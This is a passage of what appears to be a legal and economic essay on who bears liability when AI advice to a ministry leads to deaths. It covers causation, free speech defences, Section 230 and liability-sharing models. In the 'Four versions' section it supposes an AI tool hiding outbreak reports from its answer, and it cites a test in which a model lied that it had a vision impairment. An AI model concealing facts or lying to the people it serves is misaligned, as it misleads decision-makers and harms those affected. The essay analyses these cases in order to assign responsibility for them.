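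Some families may never sue because they do not know that the ministry used an AI system. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI. They add that suits become harder to bring when there are many victims or when the victims live in different jurisdictions.

### Logs, saved models and reruns

An AI system can leave better evidence than a human adviser. If the ministry used the model through the developer's servers, logs may record what officials asked, which documents they attached and what answer they received. The wording of the question could matter a great deal, because "Draft the case for ending the programme" suggests that somebody had already decided, while "Should we end the programme?" suggests an open mind.

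If the developer has saved the exact version of the model, along with its instructions and settings, investigators can ask it the ministry's question again. They would do this many times, because the answer may vary between runs. This can't be done with a human adviser, who would remember the earlier answers. If 900 of 1,000 runs gave the deadly advice, a developer that had asked the question just twice would almost certainly have found the flaw. If only two of the 1,000 did, a test of 100 runs would have had about an 18% chance of finding it. The families could use such figures to prove that the skipped test would have made a difference.

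Investigators can also correct the advice and rerun any software that processed it next. Suppose a second AI system turned the advice into a two-page briefing for the minister. Given correct advice, it might have written a briefing in favour of the programme, or it might still have recommended ending the programme because of other documents in the file. In the second case, the faulty advice probably mattered little.

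Rerunning the AI system cannot show how the minister would have decided if the briefing had been correct. A log can show that an official opened the answer, but not whether it changed the official's mind. Investigators could give the original briefing to one group of comparable officials and a corrected one to another, then compare their recommendations. This would be closer to the real decision than the persuasion experiments on survey participants, but it would only measure how officials react on average, without the pressures this minister faced.

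The minister could testify, but after 1,000 deaths they have an obvious reason to blame the software. Documents from before the consultation would be more reliable. A draft order renewing the programme, dated the day before the ministry asked for advice, would be strong evidence that the advice mattered. If a budget had already removed the programme's funding, that would strongly suggest the ministry would have ended the programme anyway.

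Courts do not need perfect access to a person's mind or to the inside of a model. Ramakrishnan points out that they decide cases about human error without fully understanding how the brain works, and argues that they can likewise judge a developer by its policies, release decisions and accident rates. Courts already decide what a person would have done if properly warned, and they could make the same kind of judgment about a minister. A separate question is whether a court should treat the minister's free choice as an intervening cause that ends the developer's liability.

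The evidence is weaker if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. The ministry could then run it on its own computers, and the developer would have no logs of the conversation. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack whose victims may struggle to show that the attacker used a particular downloaded model. The need to prove causation can therefore benefit a developer that chooses the riskier form of release. Under negligence, the developer has to weigh that benefit against the risk that a court will find the release itself careless.

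## Two legal barriers: an official's free choice and protected political speech

Even if the families in the ministry example prove that the programme would have continued without the bad advice, they could still lose. A court might decide that the ministry's own choice, rather than the advice, was the legal cause of the deaths. In the United States, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters, a court might also decide that the Constitution protects the advice as speech.

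### Legal cause and intervening choices

The deaths have countless but-for causes. The programme might have continued if the minister's parents had never met, but no court would hold them liable. Courts use the concept of legal cause to decide which but-for causes create liability. In *Kemper v. Deutsche Bank AG*, Chief Judge Diane Wood (2018) lists three considerations: whether the harm was foreseeable, how directly the defendant's act led to it, and how substantial the defendant's part was. She admits that judges have looked for a firm definition of legal cause for centuries without finding one.

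An *intervening cause* is an event or choice that comes between the defendant's act and the harm. Suppose a builder leaves a trench unlit beside a path. The builder is liable if a pedestrian falls in at night, but if a stranger pushes an enemy in, a court may hold only the stranger responsible. US courts call such an act a *superseding* cause when it has an independent origin and the defendant could not have foreseen it. Crimes and deliberate wrongs are more likely to qualify than accidents.

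### When a government makes the choice

A roadside bomb killed David Schaefer, a US soldier, in Iraq in 2009. His mother, Rhonda Kemper, alleged that the bomb came from Iran. She sued Deutsche Bank, which had stripped Iranian names from payments so that the payments would pass through US banks without scrutiny. Wood and two other appeals judges in Chicago upheld the dismissal of her suit.

Part of Wood's reasoning was that a country with as much lawful business as Iran could have used the bank's services for almost anything. By Kemper's own account, the scheme helped Iran move about $210 million to terrorist groups and organisations under sanctions, while Iran's oil and gas revenue came to $972.9 billion over seven years. Iraqi militias, Hezbollah and, most importantly, the Iranian state were among those who also had to commit crimes of their own before the bomb reached the roadside.

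Wood concludes that a state's decision to do wrong will usually supersede someone else's decision to do business with it. Otherwise, everyone who deals with that state would be liable. Buyers of Iranian oil would be responsible for Iranian bombs, and so would the British regulators who let an Iranian bank open a subsidiary in London.

Wood relied partly on a 2013 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York in a suit against the Swiss bank UBS, which had supplied Iran with hundreds of millions of dollars in banknotes. The judges accepted that the cash made it easier for Iran to fund attacks by Hamas and Hezbollah, which was enough to let the victims sue. But they ruled against the victims because the victims had not alleged that any of the UBS cash reached the attackers, or that Iran, with billions in reserve, would not have funded the attacks without it.

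The ministry example differs from these cases in two ways. The banks supplied money, which a government can spend on anything, whereas advice about a vaccination programme bears on one decision. Funding a bombing is also a crime, while ending a vaccination programme is a lawful choice that officials made in good faith. Wood's worry about liability spreading still applies, because a court that lets the families sue the developer will have to explain why they cannot also sue the newspaper columnist and the university epidemiologist whose work the ministry read.

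### Long chains and accomplices

Judges disagree about how much the length of a chain of causes matters. Mexico sued seven US gun makers over the cost of fighting drug cartels armed with the companies' weapons. The companies counted eight steps between their sales and Mexico's expenses. In 2024 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, replied that almost any accident can be split into steps. It gave the example of a sailor who falls asleep on the helm of a large ship, which moves the tiller, which turns the rudder. The ship then damages a dike, and a farmer downstream has to build a levee. The court reasoned that the farmer's expense is still a foreseeable result of the sailor falling asleep.

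The gun makers also argued that the cartels' crimes were superseding causes. The First Circuit answered with a rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. If conduct is negligent because it makes a certain act by someone else likely, that act, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal", does not end liability. This rule helps the families a great deal, because the main reason it is careless to sell ministries an untested advice tool is that a ministry might follow the advice.

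Mexico lost its suit against gun makers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), but the justices expressly declined to decide the question of legal cause. A federal statute bars most suits over the criminal misuse of guns, with an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. Mexico relied on that exception, alleging that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The makers sold through independent distributors and treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. A company does not become an accomplice by knowing that some dealers break the law and being indifferent to it.

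For contrast, Kagan described a mail-order pharmacy that supplied a small-town doctor with 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so this doctor was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy was guilty because it had encouraged the trade. It gave him special discounts and kept selling after the authorities warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

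Kagan drew heavily on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which victims of a nightclub attack by the terrorist group ISIS sued several social media companies. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. If any assistance were enough, mail carriers could be liable for what letters contain. The companies had treated ISIS supporters like a billion other users. They knew of the misuse and did too little about it, but people seldom become accomplices by failing to act.

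An accomplice can be liable for a death even if she was distant from it. The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed an earlier ruling that held Linda Hamilton liable for a killing her partner committed during a burglary, although she was not present. She had helped him turn stolen goods into usable wealth. She was liable because her help was deliberate and systematic, and violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

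The families could not sue the developer as an accomplice, since the ministry's decision was lawful and the developer never wanted anyone to die. They could instead sue for negligence, which does not require intent to harm. According to the law firm Akerman, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed that the social media decisions were "narrow in important respects". If a user is planning a crime, an AI developer is in a weaker position than a social media company. The U.S. Supreme Court lists advising among the ways of taking part in a crime, and a chatbot's answer to a particular user is closer to advice than hosting someone else's video is. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the company itself knew enough to be culpable, not just that its software had the relevant information.

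### The chatbot deaths

In most of the chatbot cases, the intervening act is the victim's own suicide. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person or brought on the mental state that led to the death. The families therefore argue that the chatbot helped cause the despair in which the victim chose to die.

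The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), by Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the app. Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that releasing the app could create a foreseeable risk of harm and therefore a duty of care. She also allowed products liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas in the conversations.

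Conway decided only whether the suit could go forward, and the ruling binds no other court. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, and no jury ever tested Garcia's account of how her son died.

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm. If that is true, the company will struggle to argue that his death was unforeseeable. In its answer, OpenAI blames his "misuse" of ChatGPT, in effect saying that he, not the company, caused the harm.

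A developer has a stronger defence when a minister made the decision than it has in the Raine and Setzer suicides. A minister is an adult with expert staff, time to reflect and a legal duty to exercise judgment, so the families of people who died because of a ministry's decision cannot argue, as the Raine and Setzer families can, that the choice was barely free. A developer would also argue that voters, not courts, should hold ministers to account for their decisions.

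Other differences favour the families. Suicide is rare among chatbot users, but an advice tool is meant to have its advice followed. The people who died in the ministry example also made no choice, so they did not bring the harm on themselves. In that respect they are more like Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after using ChatGPT, than like Raine.

### Bad information given to a public body

A California case about a job reference is closer to the ministry example than any of these. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts had written glowing references for an administrator even though, according to the suit, they knew of complaints about his sexual misconduct with students. Another district hired him, and a 13-year-old student said he then assaulted her. The Supreme Court of California let her sue the districts that had written the references.

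A misleading document led to a decision by a public body, which led to an injury to someone who had never seen the document. The court held that the writer of a reference must not misrepresent the facts when doing so creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. It relied partly on another rule in the *Restatement*, under which a speaker who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm when someone reasonably relies on it. This includes harm to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger.

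Reliance has to be reasonable, and whether it was will often decide the case. A ministry has a fair claim to reasonable reliance if it asked a tool built for health policy, supplied its own data and received a detailed answer with invented sources, but not if it typed one line into a free chatbot and ignored its own epidemiologists. The hiring district had no easy way to discover the complaints, whereas a ministry can usually check whether a disease is still circulating.

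The developer of a general-purpose model could add that it never expected a ministry to consult the model about vaccines. That argument is weak if the company advertises to governments, but stronger if it simply releases the model for anyone to download.

### Why damages for advice raise a free speech question

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. An award of damages in a suit between private parties can violate it too, because a court orders the payment. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned a $500,000 libel award to an Alabama official over an advertisement about civil rights. It held that public officials cannot recover damages for false statements about their official conduct unless the speaker knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

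Courts give political speech the strongest protection, and they almost always strike down rules that single out a viewpoint. A law penalising AI systems that recommend ending vaccination programmes, but not those that recommend continuing them, would be such a rule. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader, a state can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker directs it to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to produce such action.

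Bad advice to a ministry could never meet that test, because ending a vaccination programme is lawful and takes months, and the developer is not urging anyone to break the law. The families' case would fail if incitement were the only exception, but courts also allow liability for fraud, defamation and professional malpractice. A doctor who carelessly tells a diabetic patient to stop taking insulin can be held liable even though the advice is speech.

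#### Is AI output anyone's speech?

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment should generally protect what AI systems produce. They base this mainly on users' rights to receive information and to use the software in forming their own speech. The software's creators may also have rights, since they shape what it produces, but the paper does not claim that the software itself has any.

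The right to receive information does not depend on who sent it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. American readers had a First Amendment right to receive it without having to ask, even though foreign governments had no such right to send it. On the same reasoning, a citizen could challenge a law that stopped a chatbot from criticising vaccination policy.

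Peter Salib, a law professor, replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no human communicates anything through a model's answer, because the developer does not know what the model will produce and the user did not write it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about content moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether decisions a company hands over to an AI system still express anything the company wants to say. In *Garcia*, Conway said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech if the output turned out to be speech.

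Salib's argument is stronger for an accidental error than for a deliberate slant. Nobody at the company meant to tell the ministry that the programme could safely end. If the developer had trained the model to favour small government, the output would express a message that people had chosen, much as a newspaper's editorials do.

The listeners' argument is weaker in the ministry example than for ordinary chatbot users, because the listener is a government body. The First Amendment protects people from the government, and a US court would probably not let a developer defend itself by invoking a ministry's right to receive information. Even an individual listener has little interest in receiving false facts from a tool bought for its accuracy. But a penalty might lead the developer to make its public chatbot refuse all questions about vaccine policy, and citizens have an interest in getting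 answers to those questions.

### A book or a professional adviser?

Courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay for dangerous mistakes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms that they had identified with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that products liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court feared that the threat of liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

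The same court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products. Pilots use a chart as a tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was more like a book about using one. The judges added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Although they wrote this decades before chatbots, a tool that analyses a ministry's infection data and reports a wrong figure fits the description quite well.

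The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of printed advice in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the paper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the newspaper as a physical object. It left open whether the reader could sue under other rules, such as national negligence law. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, does count software as a product.

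Professional advisers have less protection than publishers. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court struck down a law about notices in pregnancy centres but accepted that malpractice suits are a traditional form of regulation, even though much malpractice consists of speech. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), it ruled that a man who had lost his registration as an investment adviser could go on publishing newsletters, as long as they offered the same commentary to all subscribers and did not advise individuals about their own portfolios.

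Under the distinction in *Lowe*, the ministry's tool is closer to the adviser than to a book. A book gives every reader the same text, and readers can compare it with other books. The tool answered this ministry's question, perhaps using the ministry's confidential files, and could respond to its objections. Because only the ministry received the answer, no other reader had the chance to spot the mistake.

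A developer could fairly object that it has no licence to practise, never met the client and did not know about the conversation. It also looks more like a publisher than an adviser, because it trained one model that answers millions of people. But the publisher in *Winter* had no duty to investigate partly because it had only distributed someone else's book. An AI developer builds the system that produces the answer and can test it in advance. The case for treating the developer as an adviser is therefore strongest for a paid tool designed for official decisions, and weakest for a general chatbot that a junior official happened to consult.

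### Petitioning the government

The First Amendment also protects the right to petition the government. Under the *Noerr–Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, people who try to influence government action are generally immune from antitrust liability for doing so. In the first case, railways had secretly paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry, using material that appeared to come from independent groups. The Court held in 1961 that antitrust law did not apply to the campaign, despite the deception, because the railways were seeking laws that would hurt their competitors. Many lower courts have since extended the immunity to other claims.

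The immunity would cover much of the lobbying that AI systems might do. The mass emails against southern California's plan to phase out gas heaters were petitions, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If people died because the plan failed, their families could hardly sue the company that sent the emails for persuading the air quality board.

It fits the ministry example badly, because the developer wanted only a fee from the ministry and did not seek any particular decision. A company that answers a question for a paying client is not petitioning that client, even when the client is a government.

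The immunity does not cover a "sham", in which someone uses the government's process as a weapon without caring about the outcome. The Supreme Court has also indicated that lies the law tolerates in political campaigns may lose their protection in court proceedings. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), it allowed a libel suit over letters to President Reagan about a candidate for a federal prosecutor's post, holding that writing to the president gave the author no more protection than other speech would have.

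### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so social media companies seldom have to pay for what their users post. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, an appeals court held that Section 230 barred all the claims against Google over ISIS videos on YouTube except those alleging that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to consider the immunity but decided the case on other grounds in 2023, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains.

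For AI systems, the main question is whether someone else provided the information. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) finds that the answer depends on the technical design. Language models generally compose new text by predicting the next words, and they can invent claims absent from their training data. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely reported that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a claim no other website had provided. The model may have connected his name with trade secrets because he writes about them.

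The developer of a tool that only quotes existing documents has a better claim to immunity. If the ministry's tool had reproduced a paragraph from a discredited paper, the deaths would be the same, but the developer could argue that the paper's author provided the information. Henderson and colleagues warn courts to consider which designs their rulings reward. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical safety improvements. OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defence in *Raine*, so the courts may have to decide how it applies to chatbots.

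### Four versions of the ministry example

Reversing the advice is a simple way to check whether a rule penalises a viewpoint. It does if the developer would be liable when the tool wrongly advised a ministry to end a vaccination programme, but not when it wrongly advised the ministry to keep using a vaccine that was killing people, or the other way round. It also helps to separate facts from judgments. "The disease has disappeared from neighbouring countries" is true or false, while "the money would be better spent on schools" is an opinion about policy. In each version below, the advice to end the programme rests on the first statement, which is false.

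**Honest error.** The developer ran the $5 million test and took every other reasonable precaution, but did not find the flaw. The families therefore have no negligence claim and would need strict liability, to which the First Amendment is a serious obstacle. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault on publishers for defamation. A developer would ask for the same protection when its system makes an innocent mistake about public policy. The families could answer that a defective tool is not a publication. The court in *Winter* suggested this, but only in a passing remark.

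**Negligent error.** The developer skipped the test to save $5 million, although the expected harm was $20 million. A court can penalise this without judging the policy, because the complaint is about the testing and would be the same if the advice were reversed. However, jurors who support vaccination might punish the recommendation and call it carelessness. A judge could reduce that risk by requiring them to identify the false statement of fact and the precaution that would have prevented it. I expect many courts would let such a claim past both barriers when the tool is paid and tailored, but no appeals court has settled the point.

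**Deception by the model.** The ministry gave the tool reports of outbreaks in neighbouring countries. Records show that the system processed them but produced an answer that concealed them, although nobody at the company intended this. Henderson and colleagues describe a test that shows such outputs are possible, in which a model gave the false excuse that it had a vision impairment when a human worker asked whether it was a robot. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, and they stress that AI systems do not act consciously or with purpose. A court would probably have to ask instead whether the developer was careless, for example by ignoring similar outputs in its own tests.

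Ramakrishnan proposes letting plaintiffs reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles a deliberate wrong by a person. Free speech is a weaker objection here than for an honest error, because the developer did not choose the message and the ministry had no interest in receiving it. A court can penalise the concealment of relevant facts regardless of which policy the answer favoured.

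**Deception intended by the developer.** The developer secretly trained the tool to recommend ending vaccination programmes because it hoped to sell ministries a disease-monitoring system afterwards. This version is the easiest to penalise. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, and a developer that wanted the ministry to act on a lie cannot call the ministry's decision unforeseeable. The petitioning immunity that protected the railways' deceptive campaign is a weaker defence here, because the railways were lobbying for legislation, whereas the developer deceived a client that had paid for honest analysis.

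The result changes if the developer is open about its aim. Suppose it advertises a model that argues against compulsory vaccination. The model uses accurate facts to persuade the ministry to end the programme, and 1,000 people die. The advice may have caused all the deaths, but a US court could not make the developer pay for them without penalising a viewpoint.

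## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and decision-maker

If the families' claim gets past those barriers, a court still has to decide who pays. The developer could have tested the system, the deployer could have warned that it was unreliable on vaccines, and the ministry could have asked its own epidemiologists. The court's choice may matter little for safety, according to an argument that goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, because parties that can bargain will shift the cost among themselves.

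### The bargaining argument

In the ministry example, the flaw creates an expected harm of $20 million, and a $5 million test would remove it. Suppose the ministry's epidemiologists could catch the mistake just as reliably by reviewing the advice for $1 million. If the ministry is liable, it pays for the review. If the developer is liable, it can offer the ministry a $2 million discount for promising to do the review, which costs the developer less than running the test. Either way, the ministry does the review and nobody runs the test, so the liability rule changes only who bears the cost.

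The victims don't have to take part in this bargain, as long as someone in the chain owes them compensation for the full harm and can pay it. The parties must also understand the risk they are bargaining over, and be able to write and enforce a contract cheaply. All of these conditions are doubtful when the decision-maker is a government and the victims are strangers.

Before the decision, nobody knows who will die, so the future victims cannot offer the ministry money to check the advice. They depend on a court to make somebody pay. If the law holds only the ministry responsible, and the ministry is immune from suit, nobody has to compensate them and the ministry has no financial reason to pay extra for a tested system. Limited assets have a similar effect, because a deployer with $10 million can lose no more than that.

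The ministry also cannot see how thoroughly the developer tested the system. The developer would struggle to enforce a promise to review the advice, since an official can sign a form without reading the advice. The discount would go to the treasury rather than the minister, who would bear the political consequences of a mistake.

The choice of who is liable affects safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard principle from the economics of accidents, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. But when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will do too little to prevent it.

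### A model of accuracy and checking

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a choice between a safe course and a risky one. Their "operator" both uses the AI system and acts on its output, so in this model the ministry is the deployer as well as the decision-maker. Applied to the ministry, the model works as follows:

1. The developer can spend money to raise the system's accuracy, *p*, above the level that existing technology provides for free. It then sets a price. The ministry sees the price but not the spending.
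2. The ministry buys the system and receives a recommendation. With probability *p*, the recommendation rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise it is a *hallucination*, a plausible answer without a sound basis, which is right half the time by luck. The recommendation is therefore right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2.
3. The ministry can pay to check the recommendation. A check exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
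4. The ministry keeps or ends the programme. If ending it proves deadly, the liable party pays for the harm. The ministry's reputation suffers whoever is liable.

One of their illustrations fits the ministry example if each unit stands for $500 million. Ending the programme saves the ministry $2 billion. There is a 30% chance that the disease is still circulating, which is separate from the 30% chance that the ministry would have ended the programme anyway. If the disease is circulating, ending the programme causes the same $10 billion of harm as before and costs the ministry another $2 billion in reputation. A check costs $100 million, which might include the cost of delay, and detects 80% of hallucinations.

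Suppose there are 1,000 such ministries, 700 of which could safely end their programmes. If *p* is 50%, the recommendation is right 75% of the time. The system recommends ending the programme to 525 of the 700 safe ministries and to 75 of the 300 where doing so would be deadly. If all 600 follow the advice without checking, there are 75 disasters.

If the 600 ministries check first, they avoid 60 of the 75 disasters. But another 140 keep programmes they could have safely ended, because the system was right only by luck. The remaining 400 still end their programmes, with deadly results in 15 cases.

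Liable ministries would choose to check. Without checking, their combined gain is 600 × $2 billion in savings minus 75 × $12 billion in damages and lost reputation, or $300 billion. With checking, it is 400 × $2 billion minus 15 × $12 billion, minus $60 billion for the checks, or $560 billion.

If the developer is liable instead, each disaster costs the ministry only $2 billion in reputation. Checking would then reduce the ministries' gain from $1,050 billion to $710 billion, so they don't check. Even a ministry that discovered a hallucination would expect to gain by ending its programme, provided nobody could prove that it knew.

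With these numbers, a liable ministry checks only when accuracy is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range, it keeps the programme whatever the system recommends. Above that range, errors are too rare to justify checking.

#### Why the better rule can change

Making the ministry liable gives it the right incentive to check, because it then bears all the consequences of its decision. But the developer has no reason to improve the system. The ministry cannot see how much the developer spends on accuracy, so it will not pay more when the developer spends more.

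A liable developer has a reason to invest in accuracy, because each extra percentage point lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.15 percentage points and saves $15 million in expected damages per ministry. The developer keeps investing until the next point would cost more than it saves. If the ministry catches 80% of hallucinations itself, the saving per point falls to $3 million. De Chiara and colleagues therefore warn that better human checking can lead developers to invest too little in accuracy.

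The table shows the results of the same illustration at three levels of existing technology, with the same assumed cost of raising accuracy. The net benefit is the ministry's savings minus the harm, the lost reputation, the cost of checking and the developer's investment.

| Accuracy before investment | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the ministry check? | Expected deaths per ministry | Net benefit per ministry |
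|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ministry | 50% | Yes | 15 | $0.56 billion |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 55 | $0.49 billion |
| 80% | Ministry | 80% | Yes | 6 | $1.02 billion |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 16 | $1.09 billion |
| 90% | Ministry | 90% | No | 15 | $1.18 billion |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 2.5 | $1.30 billion |

When the technology is poor, checking prevents more harm than the developer's investment does, so making the ministry liable is better. As the technology improves, checks find fewer mistakes but cost the same. Making the developer liable gives the higher net benefit once accuracy passes about 65%.

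When accuracy is between 65% and 89%, however, making the developer liable still leads to more deaths than making the ministry liable. Developer liability has the higher net benefit because the ministry saves the cost of checking and ends more programmes that it can safely end. A government that cared only about deaths would keep the ministry liable until accuracy reached about 89%, when even a liable ministry stops checking. Under ministry liability, expected deaths rise from 6 to 15 as accuracy improves from 80% to 90%, because the ministry stops checking a system that is still sometimes wrong.

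These results depend on the ministry being unable to tell how accurate the system is. If it could, it would pay more for a more accurate one, and De Chiara and colleagues find that making the ministry liable would then be the best rule at every level of technology. Published test results could help the ministry judge accuracy, but a good score on general medical questions is weak evidence that a system will give accurate advice on one country's vaccination programme.

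The 80% success rate for checks may also be too high. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose a knee injury from scans. Of the errors they made while using the AI, 45.5% came from *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. If officials are similarly prone to this bias, making the ministry liable would prevent fewer deaths than the table shows.

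A compromise would make the ministry liable if it did not check, and the developer liable otherwise. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leads to too much checking. If a court cannot tell what a check found, a ministry might check only to escape liability, and then end the programme regardless of the result.

### Official immunity

The model assumes that a liable ministry pays, but governments are often immune from suit. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) explains that the United States Congress has shielded federal employees from personal liability for torts they commit in the course of their work. Since 1946 the FTCA has allowed victims to sue the federal government instead, with several exceptions.

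If the ministry were a US federal agency, the exception for discretionary functions would probably defeat the families' claims. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the exception protects conduct that involves discretion and is influenced by policy considerations, even if the official abused that discretion. Ending a vaccination programme to save money fits that description well.

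The Supreme Court left the exception's limits unsettled in a 2025 case about FBI agents who raided the wrong house after following a GPS device. The justices let the family's suit continue and told a lower court to decide whether the exception applied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025), Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested in a separate opinion that the exception might protect only policy judgments, not every choice an employee makes. Her reading would help people whose homes agents raid by mistake, but not families suing over a policy judgment.

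One reason for such immunity is that a government that had to pay for deaths after ending a programme, but not for the waste of continuing a useless one, might never end any. Damages would also have little direct effect on the officials responsible, because a standing federal fund pays successful claims. The United States paid about $525 million under the Act in fiscal year 2022, roughly a twentieth of the harm in the ministry example.

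#### Electoral cost in place of damages

An immune ministry would not pay the $10 billion in damages under any liability rule, but it could still lose reputation, which for a minister mainly means losing votes or office. In the 50% case, checking would be worthwhile only if the ministry valued that loss at about $7.7 billion or more, nearly four times what it saves by ending the programme.

Voters may not punish the minister that severely. They would have to learn of the deaths, connect them to the decision and care enough to change their votes, all while the minister was still in office. This might happen after a measles outbreak, but it is much less likely with a vaccine against cervical cancer, where most of the deaths come decades later.

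If the ministry is immune, a rule that makes only the ministry liable leaves nobody liable. De Chiara and colleagues find that this combines the worst features of the two rules, because the decision-maker has too little reason to check and the developer has no reason to improve the system. Making the developer liable fixes the second problem, which is a strong argument for putting more of the liability on developers when officials are immune.

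*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) similarly concludes that, for products such as guns and cars, the user should pay first and the manufacturer should cover whatever the user cannot pay. According to the paper, similar results hold for wealthy users who are unlikely to be held responsible. An immune ministry fits that description, so the developer would have to cover the whole $10 billion.

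Their argument weakens when some users are more dangerous than others. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, it must charge $13 to break even, and the harmless buyers leave. The price then rises to $310 and only the dangerous buyers remain. Similarly, careful ministries might stop using an advice tool if its price covered the harm caused by reckless ones. A developer could avoid this by offering discounts to ministries that documented their checks.

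#### Shifting the blame

Making the developer liable could also help officials avoid political blame. Suppose a deadly decision would normally do $8 billion of damage to the ministry's reputation, which is enough to make it check in the 50% case. If blaming the software reduces that damage to $6 billion, the ministry stops checking, and disasters among the 1,000 ministries rise from 15 to 75. The developer would have to improve the system a great deal to offset this increase.

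The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how a government and its adviser can each try to shift the blame. In 2014 the city began taking water from the Flint River without treating it to reduce corrosion, and lead leached from old pipes. The engineering company Veolia says the city hired it ten months later for a one-week assessment that focused on carcinogens rather than lead, according to CBS News. Michigan sued Veolia, claiming that the company had prolonged the crisis by failing to identify the corrosion problem properly.

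Veolia agreed to pay $53 million to end the litigation, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Announces $53 Million Flint Water Settlement with Veolia North America* (2025). Courthouse News reports that the company denied responsibility and said the crisis was "caused by government officials". The Independent's *Firm announces $25M settlement over role in Flint, Michigan, lead-tainted water crisis* reports the company's claim that officials almost entirely ignored its recommendations, including one on corrosion control.

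Immunity did not fully protect the government in the Flint water crisis. The state and other parties paid $626 million, and Veolia paid about $79 million in total, according to the Expert Institute's *Flint Water Class Action*. These settlement amounts reflect bargaining and the risk of losing at trial, not a court's finding about how much each party was to blame. In September 2025 a federal judge also let negligence claims against the Environmental Protection Agency go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Loses Third Bid to Escape Liability for Flint Water Crisis* (2025).

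Holding the developer liable need not excuse the ministry. A court could order the developer to pay while a public inquiry established whether officials had checked the system's advice. Logs of the consultation would make it harder for either side to misrepresent that advice, and would help voters decide how much to blame the minister.

### Joint and several liability

Suppose the damages are $10 billion and a court finds that the advice caused the decision. It assigns 50% of the fault to the ministry, 30% to the developer and 20% to the deployer. These percentages are shares of blame, not probabilities of causation. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, so the developer would owe $3 billion and the deployer $2 billion. If the ministry is immune, the developer pays in full and the deployer has only $100 million, the families receive $3.1 billion.

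Under *joint and several liability*, the families can collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then ask the others to contribute. Britain's mesothelioma statute works this way. The developer in this example would have to pay at least $9.9 billion, because the ministry owes nothing and the deployer has so little money.

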